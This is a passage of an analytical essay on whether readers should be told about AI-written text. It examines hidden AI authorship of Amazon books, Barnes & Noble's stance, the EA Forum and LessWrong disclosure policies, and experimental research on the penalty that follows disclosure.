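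The study is observational, so something other than AI may explain some of the differences between years and genres. The results also depend on the detector, and a single wrongly flagged passage can move a human-written novel into the "light" group. Some of the flagged passages may be an author's own sentences polished by AI, which Amazon doesn't ask about. The researchers also had no access to what authors told Amazon, so they can't tell whether authors declared the AI text in the 2,880 books that contain a substantial amount.

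### Whether buyers find out

Amazon's decision not to show readers these disclosures would matter less if readers could detect hidden AI use themselves. Those who dislike it would post bad reviews, which would put off other shoppers and discourage authors from hiding it. For this to work, readers have to identify AI-generated text correctly most of the time, and their reviews have to reduce the author's sales.

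Reimers and Waldfogel give some support to the idea that readers punish these books. They estimate that monthly ebook releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Amazon said its own figures showed less growth but would not share them, according to the data blog FlowingData (2026). The two economists ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books through Pangram and found AI text in more than 60% of new releases by the end of 2025. That is far above the 20% in the novel study because they counted every kind of book, including travel guides and self-help, and kept those that hardly anybody buys.

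Books with detected AI text averaged 5.9 ratings each, compared with 81.9 for the rest, and 4.22 stars, compared with 4.46. The difference in the number of ratings is partly because human-written books have been on sale for longer. After adjusting for age and category, the economists estimated that difference at about 61%.

But readers may be avoiding these books because they are bad, without wondering who wrote them. Reimers and Waldfogel found that less successful authors were more likely to use AI. When they compared books by the same author, only 35 to 40% of the gap remained. The gap also shrank between 2023 and 2025, when it would probably have grown if readers were getting better at spotting AI-generated books and avoiding them.

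Dibia looked directly for suspicion of AI authorship in 863 reviews of one to three stars. The reviews covered 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories, most of them nonfiction. An AI model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected it, and Dibia checked a sample by hand. Only 38 reviews (4.4%) met the threshold. Thirteen of those were about books on generative AI, where 35% of the critical reviews expressed this suspicion. In every other category, the share was below 6%.

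Some of these reviewers had good evidence. One complained that a herb guide showed the wrong plants and that its author did not exist. Others were wrong, such as the two who blamed AI for books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT came out. Seven of the 36 reviews that Dibia could classify by evidence gave none. "AI-generated" has partly become a way of calling a book dull, so readers may accuse a human author of a dull book and miss a competent AI-generated one.

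The accusations also had no visible effect on sales rank. The 20 books with at least one accusation had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, compared with 7 for those with none, a difference that could easily be chance. One guide to making money with ChatGPT ranked second in its category with 4.1 stars, although half of its most prominent critical reviews accused it of being AI-written. Dibia studied only bestsellers, so suspicion may still keep other books off the lists.

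An accurate review hurts the reputation of only the name on the cover. An author who writes under 21 pen names can drop one that has a bad reputation and carry on with the other 20. Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) quotes Hart as saying that Amazon's algorithm favours people who publish at least one book a month, so such an author has a commercial reason to keep publishing many books anyway.

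So readers do punish careless AI-generated books, much as they punish careless books of any kind, but there is little sign that they find out which other books are AI-generated. A reader who enjoys an AI-generated thriller has no reason to investigate it, so market discipline is unlikely to protect her even if she cares who wrote it.

### Satisfied buyers or uninformed buyers

The sales figures may mean that buyers got what they liked. A single title sold 80,431 copies, and readers could look at the opening pages and reviews before paying. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond the price they pay, by about 7% in 2025. In a later revision, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they say only that the gain was modest.

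The other reading is that Amazon and the authors withheld a fact that some buyers would have used. An early version of Reimers and Waldfogel quotes a user of Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, who started a list of suspected AI books and wrote in its introduction that sellers hide AI use because nobody would buy the books otherwise. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but Hart's advice to keep quiet suggests that at least one very experienced seller also expects disclosure to reduce sales.

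The sales records fit both interpretations equally well. Suppose 1,000 people buy an AI-generated romance without knowing how it was made. Amazon records 1,000 sales whether all of them would have bought it anyway or 300 would have picked another book if they had known. The estimate of consumer surplus has the same weakness, because a book's value to people is inferred from how many of them use it, so the 300 count as satisfied customers. Blind tests of whether people like AI-written prose would not identify them either, since a person can enjoy a book and still have preferred one written by a human.

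The buyers are probably a mixture, and if so, good sales don't make it fair to withhold the disclosure from readers. The 700 who don't care would lose almost nothing from an extra line on the product page, while the 300 who do care can't get the information anywhere else. An author who honestly declared AI use might lose sales to prejudice, and that harm is real. But hiding AI use from everyone shifts the harm to readers who have a preference and can't act on it.

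Amazon could find out how many such readers there are. For books whose authors have declared AI-generated text, it could show the declaration to a random half of shoppers and compare how many in each half buy the book, finish it, return it or go on to the author's next one. If sales hardly differed, the "satisfied buyers" interpretation would look right. If sales were 30% lower among shoppers who saw the declaration, it would be hard to maintain that buyers had been getting what they wanted. Amazon would also need to track what people bought instead, because some might switch to AI-generated books whose authors had lied.

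Outside researchers could run a cheaper study by finding authors willing to confirm their AI use, telling recent buyers about it, and asking whether they would still have bought the book. People may overstate their principles in a survey, so offering them a real refund would be a better test. To learn how honest authors are with Amazon, somebody would have to compare their declarations, which only Amazon has, with detector results or, better, with drafts.

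Amazon has said little about what it owes readers here. When Rogelberg (2026) asked about the novel study for *'They're likely to get squeezed'*, a spokesperson replied that Amazon works to detect and remove books that break its guidelines, "whether AI-generated or not". That reply does not address what Amazon owes readers, because an AI-generated novel breaks no guideline if its author has declared it to Amazon and it meets the ordinary standards.

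### James Daunt's condition

James Daunt, who runs the American bookshop chain Barnes & Noble, described a different policy in an NBC interview in May 2026. He said he had "no problem selling any book, as long as it doesn't masquerade" as something else. He would stock an AI-written book if it was clearly labelled as one, was not a rip-off of someone else's work, and customers wanted to buy it. Under this policy, shoppers would learn before paying that a book was AI-written, which Amazon does not tell them.

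Many book lovers were furious, and some threatened on social media to boycott Barnes & Noble. Literary Hub's *CEO James Daunt says Barnes & Noble will stock AI-generated books* joked that the leaders of the literary world had decided to embrace their own destruction. Daunt had tempered his remarks by 21 May, according to Hershberger (2026) in *B&N CEO Responds to Criticism About Selling AI-Generated Books*.

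The next day, Rogelberg (2026) published Daunt's longer explanation in *Barnes & Noble CEO clarifies the bookseller's stance on AI-written books*. Daunt now called his position "a straightforward rejection of AI books". He said Barnes & Noble sells none that it knows of, removes them from its online catalogue, and demands that publishers label any they produce. He still would not announce a ban, partly because he did not know whether it should cover only books written entirely by AI or also those more than half written by it. He thought that decision belonged to publishers, and that customers might one day want some kinds of AI-written books, such as coding manuals.

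Daunt's critics mostly objected to the sale of AI-written books, rather than to readers not being told about them. His original condition addressed the disclosure problem reasonably well, provided that publishers told the truth. His clarification partly addressed the objection to sales, but it also gave publishers less reason to be truthful. A publisher that labels an AI-written book as Barnes & Noble demands can now expect the chain not to stock it, while one that says nothing may still get its book stocked.

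## Two forums that leave different choices to the reader

Daunt was willing to let customers decide whether they want AI-written books, as long as somebody tells them which books those are. The moderators of two online forums have tried to apply a similar condition and have published their reasons. The Effective Altruism Forum is a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. LessWrong is a related site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Both are free, so a reader who picks the wrong post loses time rather than money. Readers on both sites vote posts up or down, and the resulting score, called karma, affects how many people see a post.

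### The Effective Altruism Forum

In *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure*, Fairless (February 2026) urged the forum to adopt strong disclosure norms. The post opens by disclosing that Claude and Grammarly did a light copyedit.

The forum made disclosure compulsory in May. Tremlett and Francis (2026) announced the rule in *EA Forum LLM-use policy* and explained why they had rejected two alternatives. They decided against a ban because some writers find that AI helps them get their ideas across, and some readers don't mind. They decided against relying on votes alone because some posts look worth reading but turn out to hold a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas padded with repetition. They chose what they call the "liberal" option, which requires authors to disclose and lets readers decide whether to read.

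Authors had to put the note at the top of any post with more than 10% AI-generated text. They did not have to mention AI help with research, feedback on a draft or grammar corrections. The retired ship's engineer, whose AI system rewrote exactly a tenth of his book, would not have needed the note under this rule.

The notes were compulsory for eight weeks. Some authors who had used AI only for research, or not at all, wrote unnecessary notes. Others posted low-effort generated text under a note claiming that they had edited it substantially and stood behind it. The moderators could see this because they were already checking posts with Pangram, the detector used in the Amazon studies. They called it "remarkably accurate" but gave no error figures.

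Since 3 July, the forum has scanned every post itself and no longer requires authors to disclose anything. Depending on its score, a post gets no label or one of three: "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators set the score ranges so that some posts with a little AI text will go unlabelled. They do not label comments or the short posts called quick takes, but they ask authors to disclose AI use there. Authors can see their label by saving a draft, so they can catch a wrong one before anyone else sees it, and they can dispute it with the moderators. A dishonest author can also use the draft to keep rewording a post until the label disappears.

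The label carries no penalty. However, moderators move low-quality and off-topic posts off the front page, and Tremlett and Francis say fully AI-written posts are currently very likely to be among them. Anyone who posts generated replies to build a reputation faces a ban under an older rule against spam.

### LessWrong

LessWrong used to ask authors who wrote with AI to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word post. They also had to verify their facts and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. In the March 2026 announcement *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the moderators concede that the style condition amounted to a ban, and that they had enforced it fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones.

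Authors may now publish as much AI text as they like if they put it in a marked block that names the model. The requirement covers text that an AI system wrote, even if a person revised it, and text that a person wrote but an AI system substantially edited. Light editing and computer code are exempt, as are facts and arguments that the author found with AI's help but put into words themselves.

The site automatically rejects a post if the text outside the blocks scores too high on its detection software. This now applies to established users as well as new ones. The moderators did not publish the threshold, but they said they were lowering it. A newcomer's post is also unlikely to be approved if it consists mostly of marked blocks.

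The only definition of "substantially" is a footnote that reads "We'll know it when we see it". But Oliver Habryka, one of the site's administrators, explained in the comments that an AI system may suggest changes to a fairly small number of separate sentences, while rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs is too much. The engineer's 400 sentences might pass if they were scattered through the book, but probably not if they were grouped together.

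Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI systems, asked about a harder case. He often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose that sounds like him, and edits the result. He feared that the rule would force him to mark several popular posts as AI output. The moderators looked at the four he listed, which had all scored 0.0 on the detector, and told him they were fine. Their answer was sensible, but Nanda could not have worked it out from the written rule. An unknown author who worked the same way and scored higher would probably have been rejected.

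The blocks are also easy to miss, because little besides the typeface sets them apart from the rest of a post. One reader didn't notice that the AI-written passage in the announcement was in a block, and nearly complained that the announcement broke its own rule. A moderator explained that the design was deliberately subtle so that authors would not be put off using it, and that anyone curious could find out within five seconds. That works for readers who already suspect something, but others may never look, so the blocks do poorly on the first of the three tests of fairness.

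### Text as testimony

The moderators credit much of their thinking to *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025). TsviBT argues that how a writer arrived at their words matters to readers, even when another writer publishes the same words. Most of what people tell each other is hard to check, so listeners rely on the speaker having good reasons for it. They remember who turned out to be right and ask follow-up questions, so a person who asserts something puts some of their reputation at risk. On this view, someone who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph gets the benefit of seeming to assert it without having done the thinking that an assertion implies.

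TsviBT also holds that AI text had no mind behind it as of 2025. Many people would dispute that, but LessWrong's rule does not depend on it. The moderators say it is enough that *someone else* produced the text. They compare this with plagiarism, which steals credit and also misinforms readers about what the supposed author believes. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the honest answer may be that the author didn't write that sentence and isn't confident of it.

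This is why they turned down Nanda's suggestion of a tag showing how much AI had contributed to a post. LessWrong authors often write things like "I was surprised by this" or "that felt off to me". If a post is tagged as half AI-written, a reader can't tell whether the author was actually surprised or the AI just generated the phrase. The Effective Altruism Forum's "Partly AI-written" label has the same problem.

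Nanda offered another standard, that the author should stand behind a text as firmly as if they had written every word. A moderator agreed that this was roughly the right standard, but had been surprised by how badly people, including well-regarded users, judge whether they meet it. Authors who believe they meet it may ask the moderators for permission to leave out the blocks. The evidence that people judge badly is mostly the moderators' own experience of reading submissions. One user in the same discussion gave an example, though not quite the kind the moderators had in mind. He was two-thirds of the way through writing a long series of posts from dictation that Claude had tidied up, and he saw nothing wrong with them. He later decided that they were useless to anyone but himself and replaced almost every sentence. He mostly blamed his dictation rather than Claude, but he had still badly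 misjudged the text at first.

### Why "let the reader decide" can be unfair

Many readers don't mind AI text, and nobody has to read a forum post, so leaving the decision to readers sounds generous. The argument that this arrangement is unfair has four premises.

1. A choice about what to read is fair to the reader only if she has the information that would change her mind, at least where someone could easily give it to her.
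2. For some readers, whether AI wrote a text is information of this kind, and they depend on the author for it because they can't tell from the wording.
3. The author may gain by withholding it.
4. The reader spends her time or money before she finds out, if she ever does.

If all four are true and the author is free to say nothing, the author has made part of the reader's decision for her.

The first premise would be absurd without its last clause, because nobody chooses a book with complete information. But an author knows whether a chatbot wrote a post and can say so in about five seconds.

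Quillette's *Show Us the Prompts* gives some support to the second premise. Its author was impressed by a widely shared political essay until the prose began to look suspicious. Pangram scored the essay as 96% AI-written, but nobody in the comments section seemed to have noticed. Careful readers sometimes notice, as he did, but he had already read a good part of the essay by then.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's first policy, thought that people who feared prejudice might choose ways of working that needed no disclaimer, even if their posts got worse. An author who expects readers to penalize disclosed AI use can avoid this more easily by using AI without disclosing it.

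The fourth premise matters even where reading is free. Suppose 500 people spend ten minutes each on a generated post, and 150 of them would have skipped it if they had known. Those 150 lose 25 hours between them, while the author may have saved three by not writing it. (The numbers are made up, but any popular post will have far more reading time than writing time.)

This argument applies most strongly to voluntary disclosure, because an author who keeps quiet breaks no rule and the reader has nobody to complain to. If disclosure is compulsory, an honest author has to give the reader the information, and a dishonest one takes a risk by withholding it. The argument then applies only to the extent that the rule can't be enforced. During the forum's eight weeks of compulsory notes, moderators could catch some false notes with Pangram, but a reader couldn't tell whether a note about substantial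 editing was true.

The automatic labels change the second premise, because the reader now depends on the forum and its software instead of the author. The forum has no obvious reason to favor any particular post. But the reader still faces the software's mistakes and the small amounts of AI text that the forum has chosen to let through.

### Can't readers just judge the words?

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that readers should know what went into a post, just as shoppers should find a food's ingredients on the packet. The commenter added that disclosure needn't imply that AI text is bad, since some people might even prefer it.

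The reply in the same discussion was that food needs ingredient lists because we can't see what is in it, whereas readers can judge writing directly because all the words are on the page. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, would let votes decide which posts people see, since a reader can quickly skim a padded post and then ignore it or vote it down.

For a reader who cares only whether a post is clear and well argued, this is mostly right. She has to read some of the post to find out, but that is true of human writing too. The argument doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether the author believes the post, or who wants to hear from a person. Nick Laing, who argued for labels throughout the discussion, said votes can sort good research from bad but can't show who wrote the words. An authorship label is closer to a label on eggs from caged hens, which taste much like other eggs, than to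 an ingredient list.

The food comparison has other problems, though. A laboratory can check an ingredient list or a "gluten free" label, but it can't check a list of AI "ingredients". Ingredient lists are also printed on the back of the packet, while the forum's first policy put the note above the opening sentence. Cotton-Barratt said that this made it feel like a warning, and Tremlett acknowledged that he had partly intended it as a slight deterrent to AI drafting. A notice meant to discourage something isn't neutral information, and authors who use AI well can reasonably complain about it.

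Brad West objected that the notice discloses the wrong thing. He argued that an author who restates a chatbot's mistaken research in his own words does more harm than one who checks everything and lets AI phrase it. A LessWrong reader agreed, and would rather flag unverified facts that came from AI than AI wording. The usual answer is that an author who writes the sentence is vouching for the fact and will take the blame if it's wrong. That is a fair point, but if most statements are as hard to check as TsviBT says, many of those mistakes will go unnoticed, and neither forum's label would warn readers about them.

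### Policing thought, and notices about spelling

Some commenters find compulsory disclosure intrusive. They believe people should be free to think with whatever tools they like and should answer for the words they publish. If the results are bad, they argue, people will stop listening.

This would be a strong objection to a rule that made authors report every conversation with a chatbot, but neither forum has such a rule. Authors may use AI to research, brainstorm and criticise a draft without disclosing it, and the rules apply only to AI wording in the published post. LessWrong came closest to regulating how authors think with a clause saying that text no longer counts as human-written if the author "borrows language" from an AI system. A user pointed out that anyone who talks to chatbots a lot will pick up their terms and could never mark every one. The moderators replied that they meant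 whole phrases, and encouraged people to talk to AI systems while writing.

The rules weigh more heavily on people writing in a second language. Under the first forum's policy, they could have AI correct their grammar without saying so, but had to add a note if it redrafted the post. Some readers said they would rather see an occasional wrong word than smooth sentences that had drifted from what the author meant, but other readers may still mistake awkward English for poor thinking. A label such as "translated from the author's own draft" would be fairer to these writers than "Mostly AI-written".

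Another complaint came from a commenter called Austin, who didn't want to begin post after post with a sentence about copy-editing. He thought the forum's warning box had scared people into disclosing every use of AI, although the policy didn't require it. A single note like Fairless's, about a light copyedit, is honest and harmless, but if every author adds one, readers learn to skip them and may also skip the note saying that a chatbot wrote the whole post.

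So the complaint about clutter is a good reason for a threshold and short labels, but not for omitting disclosure altogether. Austin himself wanted to know from the first sentence if large parts of a post came straight from an AI system. Cotton-Barratt suggested a few words, such as "LLM usage: minimal", which readers could expand for details. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind a chatbot.) The forum's automatic labels are about that short. LessWrong went further to avoid clutter, and some readers didn't see its blocks.

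### Do bad writers lose their audience anyway?

If Grilo is right to trust votes, dishonest authors are less of a worry, because someone who wastes readers' time will lose karma and eventually readers, without any need for a label.

Forums are better suited to this than Amazon because the same people read them every week and can question an author in public. Readers learn something even from a reply that explains nothing, and an author who can't defend a post will probably lose some standing.

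But readers vote down posts they dislike, and some generated posts are good. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum challenged people who thought AI couldn't produce excellent work by asking which post with more than 200 karma had used the most AI. Laing had yet to see a brilliant post written in this way. Nanda's LessWrong posts partly answer the challenge, since he says they were popular and had substantial AI help. Their popularity suggests that readers found them useful, but it can't show how many knew about the AI help or would have minded. Voting doesn't protect a reader who does mind, because the posts most likely to mislead her are also the ones that other readers vote up.

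Bad reputations also take time to form. A new author has no record, and the first few hundred readers of a padded post have already spent ten minutes reading it by the time its karma falls.

### A proof and a visit to a clinic

These replies do better with some texts than others. Suppose a forum post contains this proof that the product of two odd numbers is always odd. Any odd number is one more than an even number, so call the two numbers 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Then

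(2*a* + 1)(2*b* + 1) = 4*ab* + 2*a* + 2*b* + 1 = 2(2*ab* + *a* + *b*) + 1.

The result is one more than an even number, so it is odd. A reader who follows each step knows that the proof is correct, whether it came from a professor, a chatbot or a child who copied it. The second premise fails for most purposes, because she doesn't need to rely on the author to believe the result.

She might still like to know who wrote the proof, perhaps because she enjoys mathematics as something people do or is deciding whether to hire the author. If the proof ran to forty pages, the author's record would also help her decide whether it was worth a weekend. But once she had checked every line, knowing who wrote it would add nothing to her confidence in the theorem.

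Suppose another post reads: "I visited twelve clinics in March. The records were immaculate, but I was surprised by how often the shelves were empty." A reader who is thinking of donating to the clinics can't check any of this from her desk. She has to trust that the author went, counted properly and was really surprised. The surprise matters because it suggests that an informed visitor had expected better.

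If an AI system made up the visit, the post is false. The case is more awkward if the author did go and gave the software a note reading "12 clinics, records good, 3 had no stock". Three in twelve may or may not be "often". The software may have added the surprise, because reports of this kind tend to contain some. Each word is close to the truth, but the donor still gets a worse impression of the clinics than the author had.

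The author could fix this by reading the draft carefully and changing "often" to "three times". People sign statements that lawyers have drafted for them, and we hold them to what they signed. TsviBT similarly accepts that the objection weakens as an author changes more of the text to fit what they think. But the donor can't see whether the author read the draft carefully or only glanced at it. She would learn far more from the original note, or a recording of the author dictating, than from a promise at the top of the page.

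She would learn from an honest human label that a person chose the word "surprised", but not whether that person visited twelve clinics, since people can invent a visit without software. To find out whether the trip happened, she would need dated photographs or somebody at a clinic who remembers the visitor.

According to Quillette, the commentator Richard Hanania thinks it shouldn't matter whether AI wrote an impressive essay, with a possible exception for memoirs. The exception makes sense because a memoir is entirely a first-person report. It probably covers more than he intends, though, since many essays and forum posts mix arguments a reader can follow with experiences she can't check. A post about the clinics might go on to calculate the cost of each treatment from published figures. Marked blocks, if she notices them, would show her whether AI wrote the calculation or the account of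 the visit, while the label "Partly AI-written" wouldn't.

The shipwreck history is also a mixture. Our reader can judge for herself whether its account of the sinking is coherent, but she is very unlikely to visit the archive and read the captain's letters, so she has to trust that the author did.

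## Experiments on what authors lose by disclosing

The retired ship's engineer read the captain's letters, and he could tell his readers so in the same note that admits an AI system rewrote 400 of his sentences. The note would be honest and useful, but it would probably make people think less of his book. This effect is the disclosure penalty, in which people judge a work or its author more harshly once they learn that AI helped, although the work hasn't changed. Researchers have found it with short stories, music, advertising and the grading of students' work. The penalty gives even authors who have nothing to be ashamed of a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

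### A famous composer and a first-year student

Joel Carnevale, Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent published two experiments in *Academy of Management Discoveries* in January 2026. *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* (Carnevale, 2026) describes them for general readers. In one, participants listened to a short composition, supposedly from the soundtrack of a forthcoming video game. Some believed that Hans Zimmer, the Oscar-winning film composer, had written it, and others that a first-year music student had. (Benegal actually wrote it, according to Nickels's interview with Carnevale, *Should Artists Admit They Use AI?*) Half of each group were told that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology", and the other half were told nothing about AI.

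Listeners who heard about the AI thought less of the composer's competence and reputation, even when the composer was as famous as Zimmer. FIU's own summary, *AI may boost productivity* (2026), calls the decline substantial, but neither it nor Carnevale's article gives a figure. Zimmer's fame did lead listeners to assume that he had relied on the AI less than the student had, even though the same vague phrase described both composers' use of it.

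A disclosure that doesn't say how much the AI did therefore leaves readers to guess, and they assume it did more when they have never heard of the author. The engineer is unknown, so a reader who sees "written with AI" on his book may assume AI wrote all of it, when it rewrote a tenth.

In the other experiment, every participant read about an advertising employee who had won industry awards for creative ideas. The description had one of four endings, in which the employee said they used AI for creative work, said they used it only for administrative tasks such as scheduling meetings, said they avoided AI because creativity should come from a person's own thoughts and experiences, or said nothing about AI.

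Admitting to using AI for creative work damaged the employee's reputation. Admitting to using it for administrative work did less damage, but still some, even though using AI to book meetings has no obvious bearing on someone's ideas. The employee who rejected AI altogether had no better a reputation than the one who said nothing about it.

### Why a denial earned nothing

This last result is awkward for anyone offering a human label. In Grossman's apple market, buyers assume the worst about an unlabeled box. These participants did not assume the worst about an employee who disclosed nothing, probably because they took human work for granted. If readers also take it for granted that a person wrote an unlabeled novel, an author who pays $10 for a mark won't change what they believe about her book.

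The experiment differs considerably from choosing a book in a shop, though. The employee's denial came with an opinion about creativity that may have sounded like criticism of colleagues, whereas a logo carries no such opinion. The employee had also won many awards, so there was little doubt for a denial to remove. Readers are likely to have much more doubt about an unknown novelist in a genre full of generated books.

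Researchers could show people the same unknown novel with and without a human-authorship label, and tell some of them that a third of new novels are AI-generated. If the label helped the novel only among people who had been told this, then labels, including false ones, would become more valuable as AI-generated books spread.

### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) provides the best evidence on fiction and poetry. It reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, who read a poem or short prose piece and were told that either an AI model or a person had written it. On average, people who believed AI was involved rated the same writing 6.2% lower. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments, according to SmarterArticles' *Confess and Pay* (2026).

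The researchers tried to eliminate the penalty by changing the narrator, replacing human characters with aliens and robots, giving the AI a name and a portrait, and having participants first read an article about AI's emotional abilities. Occasionally a change seemed to shrink or enlarge the penalty, but a further experiment failed to find the same effect.

All but one of the experiments used text from ChatGPT, so readers may have been reacting to poor prose. To rule this out, Raj and colleagues showed 1,572 people five winning stories, dated 2018 to 2022, from a short-story competition. Readers rated the stories lower when they believed that AI had written them, and lower by the same amount, to within a hundredth of a point, when they believed that a person had written them using AI.

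This finding is the most discouraging one for the engineer. If readers treat "with AI" and "by AI" alike, they will judge him as harshly for using AI for a tenth of the wording as they would if it had written everything. A more detailed note might help him. *Better Late Than Early*, a set of experiments with 5,272 participants, found that people judge creators as less creative if they bring in AI at the start of a project rather than at the end. On that evidence, "AI tidied my finished draft" should hurt an author's reputation less than "AI gave me the plot". *Made with AI* (2025), which combined data from TikTok with six experiments, found that AI disclosures reduce engagement because they suggest the creator made less effort, and that the loss is smaller when the disclosure signals more effort.

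The last of the 16 experiments ran in June 2024, and AI writing has improved a great deal since. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* leaves open whether the penalty will persist, shrink or reverse as people get used to such work. Better AI writing might not shrink the penalty, since readers penalised even the prize-winning stories.

### Trust in the person

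Other experiments measure what people think of the person who discloses. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 of them, with more than 5,000 participants according to Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. SmarterArticles reports that in some of these experiments, disclosing AI use cut trust in a professor by 16%, in an investment fund by 18% and in a graphic designer by 20%. These figures aren't really comparable with the 6.2% fall for creative writing, because they measure trust in a person or firm rather than liking for a text.

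Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It fell further when someone else exposed the AI use, which should encourage honesty only among people who expect to be exposed. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann trace the loss to three suspicions: that the person is working in an abnormal way, isn't really committed to the job, and has produced something that doesn't reflect their own judgement. They warn that the penalty encourages people to hide their AI use and falls on those who comply, even when their work is just as good.

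*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, which found that people who use AI at work expect others to think them less competent and less motivated, and that others do. SmarterArticles adds that the penalty disappeared among evaluators who often used AI themselves. Raj and colleagues found no such consistent pattern for stories, where people familiar with AI tools also penalised AI use. A manager who uses a chatbot every day may stop minding that a job candidate does, but still want novels to be written by people.

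### What judges prefer when nobody tells them

In a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and Paramveer Dhillon, SmarterArticles reports, judges compared unlabelled texts by 28 writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes with unlabelled texts from two kinds of AI system. One kind was a standard model working from a prompt. The other had extra training (fine-tuning) on the complete works of fifty acclaimed authors. The judges did not know the origin of any text.

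Judges who had MFA training themselves preferred the human writing to the standard model's 82.7% of the time, but they preferred the fine-tuned model's writing to the human writing 62% of the time. Lay readers preferred the AI text in both comparisons.

Trained judges valued something in the human writing that lay readers either missed or didn't care about, and fine-tuning removed most of that advantage. The humans still won 38% of the expert comparisons. These were short pieces, and a model that writes them well may not be able to write a good novel. But a reader who wants a human author can't find one by picking the passage she likes best, and a critic's recommendation may not help her either.

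### Bias or information

A reader may therefore prefer the generated story when she doesn't know where it came from, and rate it lower once she does. The lower rating does not necessarily mean that the label has prejudiced her or that her blind judgement is the true one.

There are good reasons to think these penalties reflect prejudice against AI rather than information about the work. The researchers falsely attributed the prize-winning stories to AI, which did not make the stories any worse. In several of the other experiments, people lowered their ratings of a text's quality as well as their enjoyment of it, although quality ought to depend on the words. Wu and Holmes (2026) found that listeners imagined fewer and less engaging stories when music was labelled "AI", whoever had composed it. When the composer was human, the label spoiled the music for listeners without informing them of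 anything. It is also hard to see what information would justify marking down an advertising employee for scheduling meetings with AI.

But a blind judgement may leave out something a reader values. If a widow learns that a friend's condolence letter came from a chatbot, its sentences are as kind as before, but few people would call her biased for putting it away. Readers of fiction may feel something similar. According to SmarterArticles, the label had almost no remaining effect when Raj and colleagues adjusted for how authentic people thought a piece was. That suggests readers objected more to the missing author than to the prose. This result doesn't show whether the objection is reasonable, because asking whether a story feels authentic is close to asking whether a person wrote it.

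LeeYouk similarly suggests that lower trust can be an appropriate result of learning how someone made an image. In that study of AI image labels, viewers rated posts about a war, some with AI-made or AI-edited pictures. In 26 of 135 ratings, they were comfortable with how a post disclosed AI use (or didn't need to) but had little trust in the picture.

Which interpretation is right depends on what the reader is judging. A label shouldn't change how many clichés she counts in a story or whether she thinks the ending follows from the beginning, but it can reasonably change how much she would pay for the story or whether she spends an evening reading it. Most of the experiments asked for general ratings that mix both kinds of judgment, so the measured penalty probably reflects both prejudice and legitimate preference.

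One of the 16 experiments came closer to separating them by letting participants give up a ten-cent bonus to read another sample. The label did not significantly change how many did. But ten cents is very little, and in this experiment the plain AI label did not significantly lower the appeal of the writing either. A better test would ask one group of readers to look for errors and clichés and another to name a price, and would vary the label in both groups.

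Hiding AI use would protect authors from the prejudice, but it would harm readers with a legitimate preference, as it does on Amazon. More exact disclosures would reduce the unfairness to the engineer without harming those readers, because readers would no longer have to guess what the AI did.

### Readers and writers want different things

Authors deciding whether to disclose AI use are also poor judges of whether readers need to know. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) randomly assigned 727 American adults to the role of reader or writer. Each participant was given a short scenario and asked to answer yes or no to whether disclosing the AI use in it was necessary.

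The scenarios covered writing for evaluation (such as cover letters), for learning and for entertainment. They also varied in whether the writer could have managed without AI, how much effort the writer put in, how deliberately they steered the AI, and how directly the AI's wording went into the final text.

Participants in the writer's role had 79.7% lower odds of calling disclosure necessary than those in the reader's role. If 80% of readers called it necessary, for example, about 45% of writers would. Roles were assigned at random, so the gap can't come from writers and readers being different kinds of people. People see less need for disclosure when they imagine having to do it themselves.

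That figure describes writers who gave the AI little direction. For writers who steered it towards a clear plan, with other details the same, the paper's coefficients imply almost no gap. Readers thought disclosure less necessary when the writer had been firmly in charge, while people in the writer's role tended to think it slightly more necessary. The two groups therefore disagree most about writers who let the AI lead, and a voluntary rule leaves the decision in those cases to the writers, who are the least inclined to disclose.

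Readers also saw more need for disclosure when the AI's wording went into the text with few changes. Their odds of saying yes were about two and a half times those for indirect use, which fits the forums' focus on AI wording quite well. Neither the purpose of the text nor the writer's effort made a detectable difference. The result for effort is surprising if, as Furze argues, effort earns the reader's attention. But these cases were imaginary, and someone who has spent $15 on a novel might feel more strongly about both purpose and effort.

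### What labels do to unlabelled work

If some authors disclose AI use and others don't, readers may start to treat the absence of a note as a sign of human work. LeeYouk summarises an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues that tested something similar with pictures attached to factual claims. People used labels about a picture's origin to judge whether the claim was true. When an AI-generated picture was labelled, they were less likely to believe the claim, whether it was false or true. They also became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures.

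With books, readers would be justified in being a little more confident that unlabelled work is human. If 200 of the 400 generated books in the earlier shop carried a note from their authors disclosing this, 800 books would have no note, including all 600 human ones. The chance that any one of those 800 is human would be 75%, up from 60% for the whole shop. A reader who treated them all as human would still be wrong about the 200 undisclosed generated books.

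Authors also gain more from staying silent as others become more honest. If 360 of 400 generated books carry a disclosure, 94% of the books without one are human-written, and the 40 authors who stay silent benefit from the resulting presumption that their books are too.

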